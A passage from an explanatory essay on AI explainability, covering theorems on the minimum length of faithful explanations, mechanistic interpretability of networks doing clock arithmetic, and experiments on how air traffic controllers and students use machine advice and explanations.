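*Q*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability that the system gives this output, so the first term measures how badly the system performs. It is 0 if the system is certain to give the right output, and 10 bits if the system does so one time in 1,024. This term, the log perplexity, is a standard score for language models.

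The explanation *e<sub>X</sub>* describes what the system does with the input *X*. It is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. *C*(*Y*|*X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *Y* from *X*, so it measures the complexity of what the environment requires.

The inequality holds because anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities and use them to design a code that gives likelier outputs shorter labels. An output with probability *Q* gets a label of about −log<sub>2</sub> *Q* bits. The explanation and the label together act as a program that produces the output *Y* from the input *X*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

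Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits given their inputs, and the system's average log perplexity is 1,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then average about 9,000 bits per input. At 7 bits per character, this is nearly 1,300 characters, or more than 200 words. A shorter explanation would require a worse system, a simpler environment or less than complete faithfulness.

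An explanation can be faithful to a model that is itself wrong, so accepting a worse system can be a way to get a faithful explanation. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes tests on formulas that a program had fitted to data. On one dataset, some formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the attempts to explain the formulas succeeded. Operators rarely want a worse system, and Suzuki and Wang expect that explanations in most applications will be less than completely faithful instead.

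The theorem uses length in place of interpretability because interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition. If every interpretable explanation is short, then proving that no short explanation exists also rules out an interpretable one.

If an explanation could be any length, a model's code and weights would be enough, since they describe its behaviour completely. But 7 billion weights of 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits, and a person reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need about 14 years to read them. Suzuki and Wang also consider long explanations that are easy to follow because they are regular, like the million repetitions of "01". Any such explanation has a short equivalent, so the theorem covers it too.

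### When the inequality has force

The inequality requires a long explanation only if the outputs are complicated. A chatbot's page of text may have a complexity of thousands of bits, but the collision-avoidance network described earlier has five possible advisories, and 3 bits are enough to name any of them. For that network, the right-hand side is too small to set a useful minimum length for explaining an advisory.

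The limit applies again when one explanation has to cover many decisions. One can treat a million traffic situations as a single input and the million correct advisories as a single output. If no program shorter than 100,000 bits can produce those advisories from the situations, a completely faithful explanation of a system that always gives the correct advisory must also be about 100,000 bits long. The premise about length is therefore much more plausible for a whole policy than for a single piece of advice.

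Suzuki and Wang mention that counting the network's internal state as part of its output also makes the outputs complicated. The theorem then applies to explanations of what happens inside the system as well as what comes out. An explanation of several thousand activations could be very long even if the system had only two possible recommendations.

Complexity due to chance does not lengthen the explanation. If the correct outputs in an environment are a sequence of coin flips, *C*(*Y*|*X*) is large, but no system can predict the flips, so the log perplexity is just as large and the two cancel. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the outputs are complicated and a good system can still predict them. Suzuki and Wang prove that this can happen with an extreme example, an environment where the correct output is always the same long string with no pattern. A system that has memorised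 the string predicts it perfectly, and a faithful explanation of that system must contain the string in some form.

Suzuki and Wang accept that a short program might perform well at medicine, conversation or air traffic control, in which case their theorem would be no obstacle to explaining it. They doubt that such a program exists, because computers could not write good text until language models became very large. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Today's models may be large because current training methods need them to be, and a better method might find a much smaller program for the same task.

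### What the missing bits are worth

Even if a complete explanation is too long to send, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, which neither theorem addresses, that what the message leaves out can matter to the decision.

Suppose a system distinguishes 1,024 equally likely traffic situations, and its operator has four possible actions, each best in 256 of them. Identifying the situation takes 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, but naming the best action takes only 2. The other 8 bits distinguish between situations that call for the same action. An operator who is told only the best action will therefore do as well as one who receives all 10 bits, even though the message omits 80% of the information.

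Now suppose that the advice is wrong in 64 of the 1,024 situations, because following it would send an aircraft into a neighbouring sector that is already overloaded. The system tracks traffic in that sector, so the 10 bits include the overload. But the designers trained the system only to keep aircraft apart, so its advice does not take into account the effect of overloading another controller. The operator would care about this but cannot see the neighbouring sector, so the 2-bit message is misleading in those 64 situations, or 6.25% of the total.

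One more bit would prevent this. It would be 1 in the 64 bad situations and 0 in the rest, so an operator who saw a 1 would know to look for another action. The system has enough information to compute this bit but cannot determine that it is the one to send.

Guessing which yes-or-no fact to send would not help much, because most such facts about the situations are unrelated to the overloaded sector. If the system sent a bit that split the situations into two groups at random, about one in 16 in each group would still be bad.

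There are about 2<sup>341</sup> ways to choose 64 situations out of 1,024. If the 64 followed no pattern, the operator would need about 341 bits to specify them to the system, just so that it could add one bit to its messages. In this example they do follow a pattern, so a few words such as "avoid overloading the next sector" would be enough, but someone has to realise that the system needs to be given them.

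Choosing what to say can therefore be harder than saying it briefly, so some researchers work on methods for selecting a message's content. The theorems about length apply equally to the harmless and harmful versions of this example, because the 2-bit message leaves out the same 8 bits in both.

### Explanations that are nearly right

Operators seldom need a completely faithful explanation, and a slightly less faithful one can be much shorter. Suppose a system chooses between two actions in a million situations. It follows a one-line rule in 99% of them and does the opposite in the other 10,000, which have no pattern. The one-line rule is a 99% accurate explanation. A complete explanation would also have to identify the exceptions, which takes about 81,000 bits, or roughly 2,000 words of English text. Suzuki and Wang's theorem applies only to complete explanations, and they leave limits on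 partly faithful ones to future work.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that explanations of black box models are not good enough for such decisions. If an explanation is correct only 90% of the time, a reader who cannot tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it. The paper recommends instead building models that are simple enough for people to follow.

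This objection is strong when a wrong explanation looks like a right one, as with the overloaded sector. It is weaker when the operator can recognise the exceptions. A controller who knows that a rule fails during thunderstorms can use it safely on a clear day, even if thunderstorms make up a tenth of the year. The remedy also depends on the domain, because some domains may have no simple model that performs well.

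### Explaining one decision

In the example with 1,024 situations, a table of the whole policy takes 2,048 bits, while the advice for the current situation takes 2 bits. Because an operator usually has only one decision to make at a time, this difference is the strongest reply to the claim that short messages must be incomplete.

A local explanation such as "conflict with B" also has to hold in similar situations. Researchers often test this by measuring how well it predicts the system's output across many of them. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can do well on this test, because it is accurate on average, and still be wrong in the situations it describes.

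For example, suppose that an explanation is wrong in 50 of 1,000 nearby situations, or 5%. If B is in conflict in 60 of the 1,000, all 50 errors could be among those 60, and the explanation would be wrong in most of the cases it was meant to explain. In the paper's experiments, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour near one input, had the lower average error. It lost this advantage when the test covered only the situations that the explanation had singled out.

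### Short programs that nobody can use

A short explanation may also be useless. The shortest program for any task has no redundancy, because any pattern in it could be used to shorten it further. To a reader, it would look much like a list of coin flips. People rely on familiar names, examples and repetition, which take up space, so an explanation they can follow will usually be longer than the theoretical minimum.

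A short explanation in plain English may completely specify a machine's behaviour without helping people understand it. A machine would play perfect chess if, in every position, it chose the move that guaranteed the best result against any reply and broke ties alphabetically. A few pages of code could carry out this rule, given enough time, so the machine's Kolmogorov complexity would be small. But the rule would not help a spectator who asked why the machine had moved its knight, because working out what it implies for one position could require an astronomically long search.

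Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores how long the program takes to run. Suzuki and Wang name this as a limitation of their work. The complete policy for chess has a short description, contrary to the second premise, but operators would be no better off with it because it would take too long to run.

### Networks that add by trigonometry

An unfamiliar way of solving a problem can still have a short and useful description. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network with more than 200,000 weights to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is clock arithmetic, like 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes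 through the data it could also add nearly all the other pairs.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the two angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of approximately

Σ α<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

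where *a* and *b* are the two numbers, each α<sub>*k*</sub> is a constant, and *k* takes only the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With only one value of *k*, some wrong answer would also get a cosine above 0.998. With five, a wrong answer that does well on one cosine does worse on others, so the right answer stands out.

The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all pairs of numbers and possible answers, and this formula accounts for 95% of their variation. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly. The formula's scores gave better results than the network's own, so the remaining 5% seems to have been mostly noise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same trigonometric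 pattern in every training run from random starting weights, which suggests that the pattern was not an accident of one network.

The case separates two premises that are easy to confuse. A network's method may match nothing that people do, as the first premise holds, but still be describable in a single sentence. The case is weaker evidence about complicated domains, because its task is simple enough to have a one-line rule.

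The short description was also incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues worked out what went into and came out of the network's middle layer, but not how that layer turned one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a related design that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. This network finds the point midway between the two points on the circle, which lies at half the sum of their angles. Its middle layer then doubles that angle.

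The layer does the doubling by approximating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles' total area is close to the exact area, which is proportional to cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59). This account let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running it on every possible pair of numbers.

They also explained how the network handles a weakness in its method. When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't indicate a direction, so that frequency contributes almost nothing to the answer. The network compensates with extra frequencies, each twice one of its main ones. "It adds angles" is true of both this network and the earlier one, but it leaves out that one of them has this weakness.

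A short explanation also leaves out the small ways in which a trained network departs from its ideal method. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes an attempt to prove that small networks could reliably pick the largest of several numbers. The better the researchers understood a network, the shorter they could make the proof. But they could not compress the network's many small errors, which had no apparent structure and added up when the proof had to allow for the worst case. Even these toy networks seem to combine a simple rule with irregular deviations from it, and a complete explanation has to include both.

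The size or apparent complexity of a model is a poor guide to how long a useful explanation must be. In tests on fitted formulas, *Evolving Explanations* found a correlation of only 0.28 between a formula's complexity and the length of the explanation it needed. The formulas were all small (3 to 17 parts), so the correlation could be stronger over a wider range of sizes.

A short description can also exist for years without anyone finding it. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add, because researchers analysed both with the same mathematical tool and found that the multiplying networks used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the tool made the method look messy. These networks convert each number into its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number on the clock, and then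 add the logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. When the researchers used a tool suited to multiplication, they found only a few frequencies. "It adds discrete logarithms" is now a complete enough answer for many purposes, but it is short only for a reader who already knows what a discrete logarithm is.

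## What makes a message usable by an operator

The argument's third premise is that an operator can use only a short message. That premise leaves open what counts as using a message and whether length is what limits the operator. Experiments bear on both questions, and several involved working air traffic controllers.

### Actionable, accurate, understood and trusted

To make the earlier definition of an actionable message exact, let *s* be the situation, *a*<sub>0</sub> the action the operator would take without the message, *a*<sub>m</sub> the action they take after receiving it, and *V*(*a*, *s*) the value of the outcome. The message is actionable in that situation if

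*V*(*a*<sub>m</sub>, *s*) > *V*(*a*<sub>0</sub>, *s*).

The value covers everything the operator is responsible for, including safety, delay and work passed on to colleagues. An action includes its timing, so a message can be actionable because the controller makes the same turn a minute sooner. Time spent reading the message counts against it. A type of message is actionable on average if the difference between the two values, averaged over all the situations in which operators receive it, is positive.

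Whether an operator can act on a message depends on what they already know and what they are able to do. "Conflict with B" helps a trainee who had overlooked B, but adds nothing for a controller who had already seen it. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes trials of a Spanish tool that proposed flight delays a day ahead to relieve overloaded sectors. One proposal could cover several sectors, and planners had to implement all of it or none, so they could not act on only the part they agreed with.

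Three other properties are easy to confuse with usability. A message is accurate if what it states is true, understood if the operator can tell what it means, and trusted if the operator is willing to rely on it. A message can have any one of the four properties without the other three. Suppose the controller in the invented case plans to have aircraft A descend 1,000 feet, which will cause a second conflict a few minutes later.

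- **Only accurate.** The screen shows "unit 212: 4.7", a correct reading from the network. The controller has no idea what it means, ignores it and sends A down.
- **Only understood.** The screen shows "B is about to descend". This is false, and the controller can see from B's flight plan that it is false, so sends A down as planned.
- **Only trusted.** A software fault puts a green tick beside the descent. The controller has never learned what the tick stands for but has come to rely on it, and sends A down.
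- **Only actionable.** A false alarm appears as garbled text. The controller cannot read it and assumes it is a fault, but glances at the traffic below A to be safe, notices an aircraft that will soon want to climb, and turns A instead.

Accuracy, understanding and trust usually make a good decision more likely, but measuring them alone doesn't show whether a message was actionable. To show that, a researcher has to compare what operators do with and without the message, and needs a standard for judging which action was better. Air traffic control often lacks such a standard, because many different instructions will keep two aircraft apart.

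### The MAHALO experiment

The largest controller experiment described here came from MAHALO, a project funded by the European Union's air traffic research programme. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues asked whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own style, advice with more explanation, or some combination of the two. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 Italians with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 Swedes with an average of 16.5.

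Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts without help. These were six traffic scenarios, each repeated six times, and each contained two aircraft on course to collide at the same altitude. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and, once per run, advised a change of heading to resolve a conflict. The advice came from one of three sources:

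- a personal model, meant to match how that controller had resolved the same conflict before;
- a group model, a neural network trained on the controllers' combined solutions;
- an optimised model, which ignored the controllers' habits and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The advice also came with one of three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would bring the aircraft into conflict. The highest added text explaining the solution and giving the intended distance between the two aircraft at their closest point.

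Each controller saw all nine combinations of three sources and three amounts of explanation in each of two scenarios, for 18 runs, so the researchers could compare each controller's responses across conditions. Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish version let them reject the advice and move the other aircraft. After they responded, the simulation paused while they rated the advice.

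The source of the advice made a difference, though the preferred source varied:

| Site and scenario | Advice that controllers usually accepted unchanged | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Separation sought by the optimised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Optimised | 6.6 nautical miles |
| Italy, B | No significant difference | Depended on the explanation | 7.7 nautical miles |
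| Sweden, A | Personal | Personal and optimised | 10.7 nautical miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group | 10.5 nautical miles |

Workload and response time hardly changed with the source of the advice. In the Italian scenario B, controllers reported a higher workload as the advice became less personal, but no two sources differed significantly. In the Swedish scenario A, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. Ratings of understanding varied significantly only in Sweden, where controllers seemed to find group advice harder to understand in scenario A and optimised advice harder in scenario B.

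The amount of explanation had no main effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond more favourably to more explanation, but their responses were slightly less favourable. One reason may be that controllers already understood the advice with little explanation. When Swedish controllers saw personal advice as a bare line, the middle half of their ratings for "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale.

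Westin and colleagues suggest another reason. They split the controllers at each site in half by how close each one's usual separation was to the optimised model's target. As the explanation became fuller, the closer half tended to respond to optimised advice as well as before or better, while the other half tended to respond worse. In the Italian scenario B, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the planned separation, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation showed the target, so controllers who preferred a different one could see what they disliked. Averaged together, the two reactions would largely cancel.

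If that is right, the explanations worked in a way that acceptance scores do not measure, because an explanation is useful when it leads an operator to overrule unsuitable advice. But the groups compared had only nine or seven people, the researchers ran many statistical tests, and the pattern had exceptions. The experiment also could not show whether the controllers who overruled the advice chose better actions, since the researchers recorded how far controllers departed from the advice but had no independent measure of which separation was best.

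The study also used only two scenarios, each with a single two-aircraft conflict, and controllers met each scenario nine times in the main experiment. The researchers constructed the personal advice themselves, from whatever patterns they could find, instead of training a model for each controller. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a network on one person, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction. This may be why Italian controllers in scenario A rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the advice built to imitate them.

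The experiment also had almost no concept gap. The optimised model adjusted a conventional formula for avoiding collisions, and the main settings it learned were how much separation to seek and how far ahead to act. A text that gives the target separation therefore reports much of what the machine had learned, in a unit that controllers use every day. The result shows how controllers respond to a short, true explanation in their own terms, but we cannot infer from it how they would respond to a system that was acting on something they had no word for.

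### Advice that matches what the operator would do

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of design guidelines based on the project, sorts systems by whether they do what the controller considers right and whether the controller understands why. It concludes that controllers benefited most from personalised advice with little explanation, and that a system that does the right thing does not need to explain itself.

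This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "the right thing" here means roughly what the controller would have done anyway. Such advice can save time or reassure, but it seldom leads to a better choice of action, so by the definition above it is seldom actionable. Unsurprisingly, people don't need reasons for a plan they already hold. Advice is most useful when it is better than the operator's own plan, and then the operator needs a reason to give up that plan. Cocchioni and colleagues accept this and recommend saving explanations for when the system and the controller disagree. They also warn against building systems that only imitate controllers. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the European Union's public summary of the project, controllers were reluctant to act on the system's proposals without inspecting them first.

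### Experts who preferred the bare solution

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), from a related project, tested richer explanations on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. It used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds by combining and altering the best ones. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading up to a conflict, studied the algorithm's proposal for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use themselves, and answered questions.

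The proposal appeared in one of three forms. The "black box" showed only the solution. The heat map added green and red areas to show where each aircraft could and could not safely go, based on all the solutions the algorithm had tried. The storyboard showed the solution as a series of steps, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, as did 6 of the 10 students. Participants overall also said they understood the black box better than the storyboard, although the storyboard explained more. Asked whether they understood how the algorithm had arrived at its advice, experts gave the black box an average of 4.0 out of 5, the heat map 3.5 and the storyboard 3.2, though these differences were not statistically significant. Experts said the bare solution was clearer and let them decide sooner. Some participants pointed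 out that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

These are ratings and preferences, and Hurter and colleagues do not report whether people drew better solutions with one display than with another. The name "black box" is also misleading. That display left out the algorithm's reasons, but it gave the instructions for each aircraft and the order in which to issue them. It also showed the consequences of following the advice, namely the path each aircraft would take and the smallest distance between them.

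### What, why and what next

Researchers on human–machine interaction use the term "agent transparency" for showing operators a system's workings. Their most widely used scheme, the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, has three levels. Level 1 shows what the system is doing or trying to do, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions, often with their uncertainty. For the invented aircraft, level 1 could be "Turn A right 15 degrees", level 2 could add "levels may not hold", and level 3 "A passes 6 miles behind B, back on route in 8 minutes".

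The levels classify what a message is about and do not guarantee that it is faithful. They are cumulative, so a level 3 display normally includes everything from levels 1 and 2. If operators do better with it, researchers cannot tell whether the reasons or the forecast helped. The black box in Hurter and colleagues' study does not fit the scheme, because it combined level 1 with part of level 3 and left out the reasons.

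van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work published between 2000 and January 2021. Of 1,714 search results, 17 met their criteria, and about half of those concerned military tasks. The overall trend favoured transparency. It tended to improve performance when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could step in, and did little when they only monitored it. Only two experiments found that it increased mental workload, and in one of those the extra load seemed to come from having more text to read.

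Where information appears may matter as much as what it contains. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson covered in the review, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster to faults and noticed more of them when the control displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. In a later experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. With those displays, operators did no better overall and noticed fewer deviations than without them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the position of the information may not be the whole explanation.

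Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, usually students, which limits how well the findings apply to messages for professionals. Many experiments also measured situation awareness, which is how well people perceive what is happening, understand it and can predict what comes next. Better situation awareness doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

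### More information and faster decisions

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that 131 students made decisions faster when they were given more information, which suggests that length is not the main limit on what operators can use. In each of 200 simulated missions, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, as well as on conditions such as rain along each route. The weights of the first three factors changed from mission to mission. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

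In the low-transparency half of the experiment, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the high-transparency half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and included three bar charts of how the aid had calculated the scores. The task had a correct answer, so the experiment could measure something close to actionability.

With the fuller display, students took an average of 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 11.7 with the sparser one, and reported slightly less workload. They accepted good advice 91% of the time, up from about 86%, but rejected bad advice at nearly the same rate, 73% compared with 72%. Because three-quarters of the advice was good, these rates imply that the share of correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because students accepted good advice more often.

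More information saved time because the bar charts spared the students calculations they would otherwise have had to do in their heads. The length of a message is therefore a poor measure of how much time a reader needs, because readers also spend time working out whatever the message omits.

The students' failure to reject more bad advice is more troubling, because the explanation in this task was faithful by construction. When the aid overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. The factors were also familiar and had ordinary names. Even so, the explanation seems to have made students more willing to agree with the aid but no better at catching its errors. People who must read quickly may assume that advice is sound because it comes with reasons.

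Half of the students also saw a very short message with each recommendation, labeling the aid "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Students clearly used them, rejecting bad advice 74% of the time when the aid was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. Overall, though, they did no better than students who never saw the labels, so the message was accurate and understood but, on average, not actionable.

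Students could have made better choices by using those labels. In practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly about 83% of the time. They would have been right in about 86.5% of missions if they had followed every highly confident recommendation and matched their practice accuracy when choosing for themselves in the other half. With the sparser display and the labels, they were right in about 83%. They either did not have a good rule for using the labels or did not apply it.

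In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the explanation from the advice by giving 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a lot, with or without a recommendation. Students made faster and more accurate decisions with a recommendation, but were worse at telling whether the accompanying information was correct. Extra information significantly improved their accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. A bare instruction may therefore be incomplete, but replacing it with facts alone is not a remedy. Operators seem to need the advice to use the facts, but the advice also makes them less likely to check those facts.

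Both experiments used students, tasks lasting seconds and aids whose reasoning fitted neatly into named factors. The studies of concept-based explanations bear on whether explanations improve decisions more generally. The important finding for the third premise is that people can use quite a lot of information in ten seconds if it is well arranged, but cannot be relied on to check it.

### What controllers have time for

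If reading speed were the only limit, messages could be fairly long. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so the 200-word explanation in the earlier example of Suzuki and Wang's theorem would take about 50 seconds to read, out of the six minutes available in the invented case.

But controllers have other aircraft to watch while they read. Valle and colleagues tested a second system with Spanish controllers in a three-day simulation. It checked the next ten minutes for conflicts and suggested how to resolve them. The suggestions first appeared on a separate screen, but the researchers later moved them onto the radar screen because controllers should not look away from it in such safety-critical work. Most participants said that they often had very little time during conflicts, and that more information from the system would not necessarily have added to what they could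 already see from experience.

These controllers said they needed five things from the table of conflicts: which aircraft were involved, how much time remained, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft could return to its planned route. They wanted one solution by default and the option to ask for others. The five items describe the problem, the action and what happens afterwards, but not the reason for the advice, much like the black box that Hurter and colleagues' experts preferred. The MAHALO guidelines similarly suggest that when time is short, it is enough to show the separation that the advice will produce.

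A forecast of consequences, such as "levels may not hold", suits a short message because the operator can use it without understanding how the system works. But it covers only the consequences that someone chose to include. A message listing all five Spanish controllers' items could still omit an overloaded neighboring sector, as in the earlier example of the 2-bit message.

In interviews, controllers gave similar accounts of when they want reasons. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, spending two to three and a half hours with each. The researchers described an imaginary system that proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another, then asked about 11 purposes an explanation might serve. All eight controllers wanted explanations to help them write reports afterwards,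 and seven wanted them to justify a decision to a supervisor. Seven said they did not need an explanation when the system's proposal matched their own assessment.

Controllers most often wanted explanations for purposes they ranked as least important to their work, and mostly after the decision had been made. An explanation given then can't improve that decision, though it may improve later ones. The case that matters most for actionability is when the controller disagrees with the system. Half wanted an explanation in that case, and the rest did not or were undecided. One said there was no need for reasons after rejecting the advice, while another said an explanation could completely change the decision. None of them had used the system, so their answers are better evidence of what controllers expect than of what would help them.

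The interviewees also proposed ways around the limit on length. One suggested a "Why?" button to bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic, and others wanted to switch explanations on and off. Another thought a few keywords would be enough during live work, such as "Aircraft A heading xxx deconflicted with Aircraft B heading yyy". They wanted pictures and fuller accounts for reviewing the traffic later. A button lets operators decide when an explanation is worth the time, but it helps only those who suspect that something is missing, and a sensible instruction with a true reason gives them no grounds to suspect it.

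One experiment gives some support to the earlier suggestion that operators could do their long reading in advance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit, which matches what Tatasciore and colleagues found with their vehicles. The third premise therefore holds only for what an operator can take in at the moment of decision.

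Some operators already act on machine outputs without an explanation. When too many flights are due to enter a part of European airspace, an algorithm called CASA, run by the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, assigns delays automatically. According to Valle and colleagues, the staff who manage traffic flow treat CASA as a black box and trust it because it solves the problem. Participants in their trials thought they would come to trust a new system the same way, through continued use, and some saw little need for explanations. They often accepted solutions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as those solutions resolved the conflict.

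This kind of trust depends on the operator's ability to notice when the system goes wrong. Valle and colleagues tested this by making their conflict system malfunction while it was issuing instructions by itself, and in every run the controller noticed and took over. The researchers had expected this because the participants were well trained and still did the job by hand. The controllers warned that they would lose the skill to step in after years of only monitoring such a system.

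## Explanations built from concepts people already have

The systems in the controller trials gave their advice in headings, levels and distances, which controllers already use. Most research in explainable AI similarly tries to use a fixed human vocabulary to describe networks whose internal variables have no names. The resulting messages are easy to read, but they may not describe the network faithfully.

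### The DARPA programme

From 2017 to 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA paid eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the aim was to create systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions such a user would ask, including why the system did not do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error.

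Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that some teams found that work on explanation could also improve accuracy, although the programme had assumed that the most accurate methods would be the hardest to explain. Turek describes one case in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, in which software compared the parts of a picture behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. This raised accuracy on photographs of similar aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

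The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation but managed only descriptive ones. Gunning and colleagues concluded that there is no universal solution, because a doctor, a patient and a review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, also concluded that explanations must be highly tailored to their scenario. Gunning and colleagues further concluded that the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

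### One photograph of a retina

Much of the work on explaining networks in human terms uses three techniques, and one medical image can show how their messages differ. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for six kinds of abnormality, including tiny bulges in blood vessels (microaneurysms), bleeding and the growth of new vessels. In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) trained networks to grade photographs of the retina. One of their examples shows an eye with new vessels, which makes it grade 4. Suppose a doctor has a minute to look at this photograph and a network's grade for it.

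### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, measures how much the output changes when an input is added to a set of other inputs, and averages this change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Inputs that have not yet been added take values from other examples.

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph has two regions, one with new vessels and one with bleeding. The network's score for grade 4 is 0.9 for the whole photograph and averages 0.1 when both regions are replaced with regions from other photographs. The score is 0.5 when only the vessel region is kept and 0.3 when only the bleeding region is kept. Adding the vessel region therefore raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average of the two,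 0.5. The same calculation gives the bleeding region 0.3. The two attributions add up to 0.8, the full difference between 0.9 and 0.1, a property called completeness.

The doctor would see a heat map, brightest over the new vessels. Storås and Sundgaard object that heat maps do not explain why an area matters. The doctor learns where to look, but can't tell whether the network is responding to the vessels or to a camera artefact beside them.

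A more basic problem arises when people use the scores to predict what the network would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's slope along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.

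When a model has only one input, completeness allows only one score for it, the output minus the average output. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the score is +0.3, whether the risk rises or falls as the input increases from that patient's value. A reader may take "+0.3" to mean that lowering the input would lower the risk, when it could raise it.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near an example, such as "the output rises with this input" and "it falls". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second kind of behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. For any model class flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, the guaranteed values satisfy

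specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing at random.

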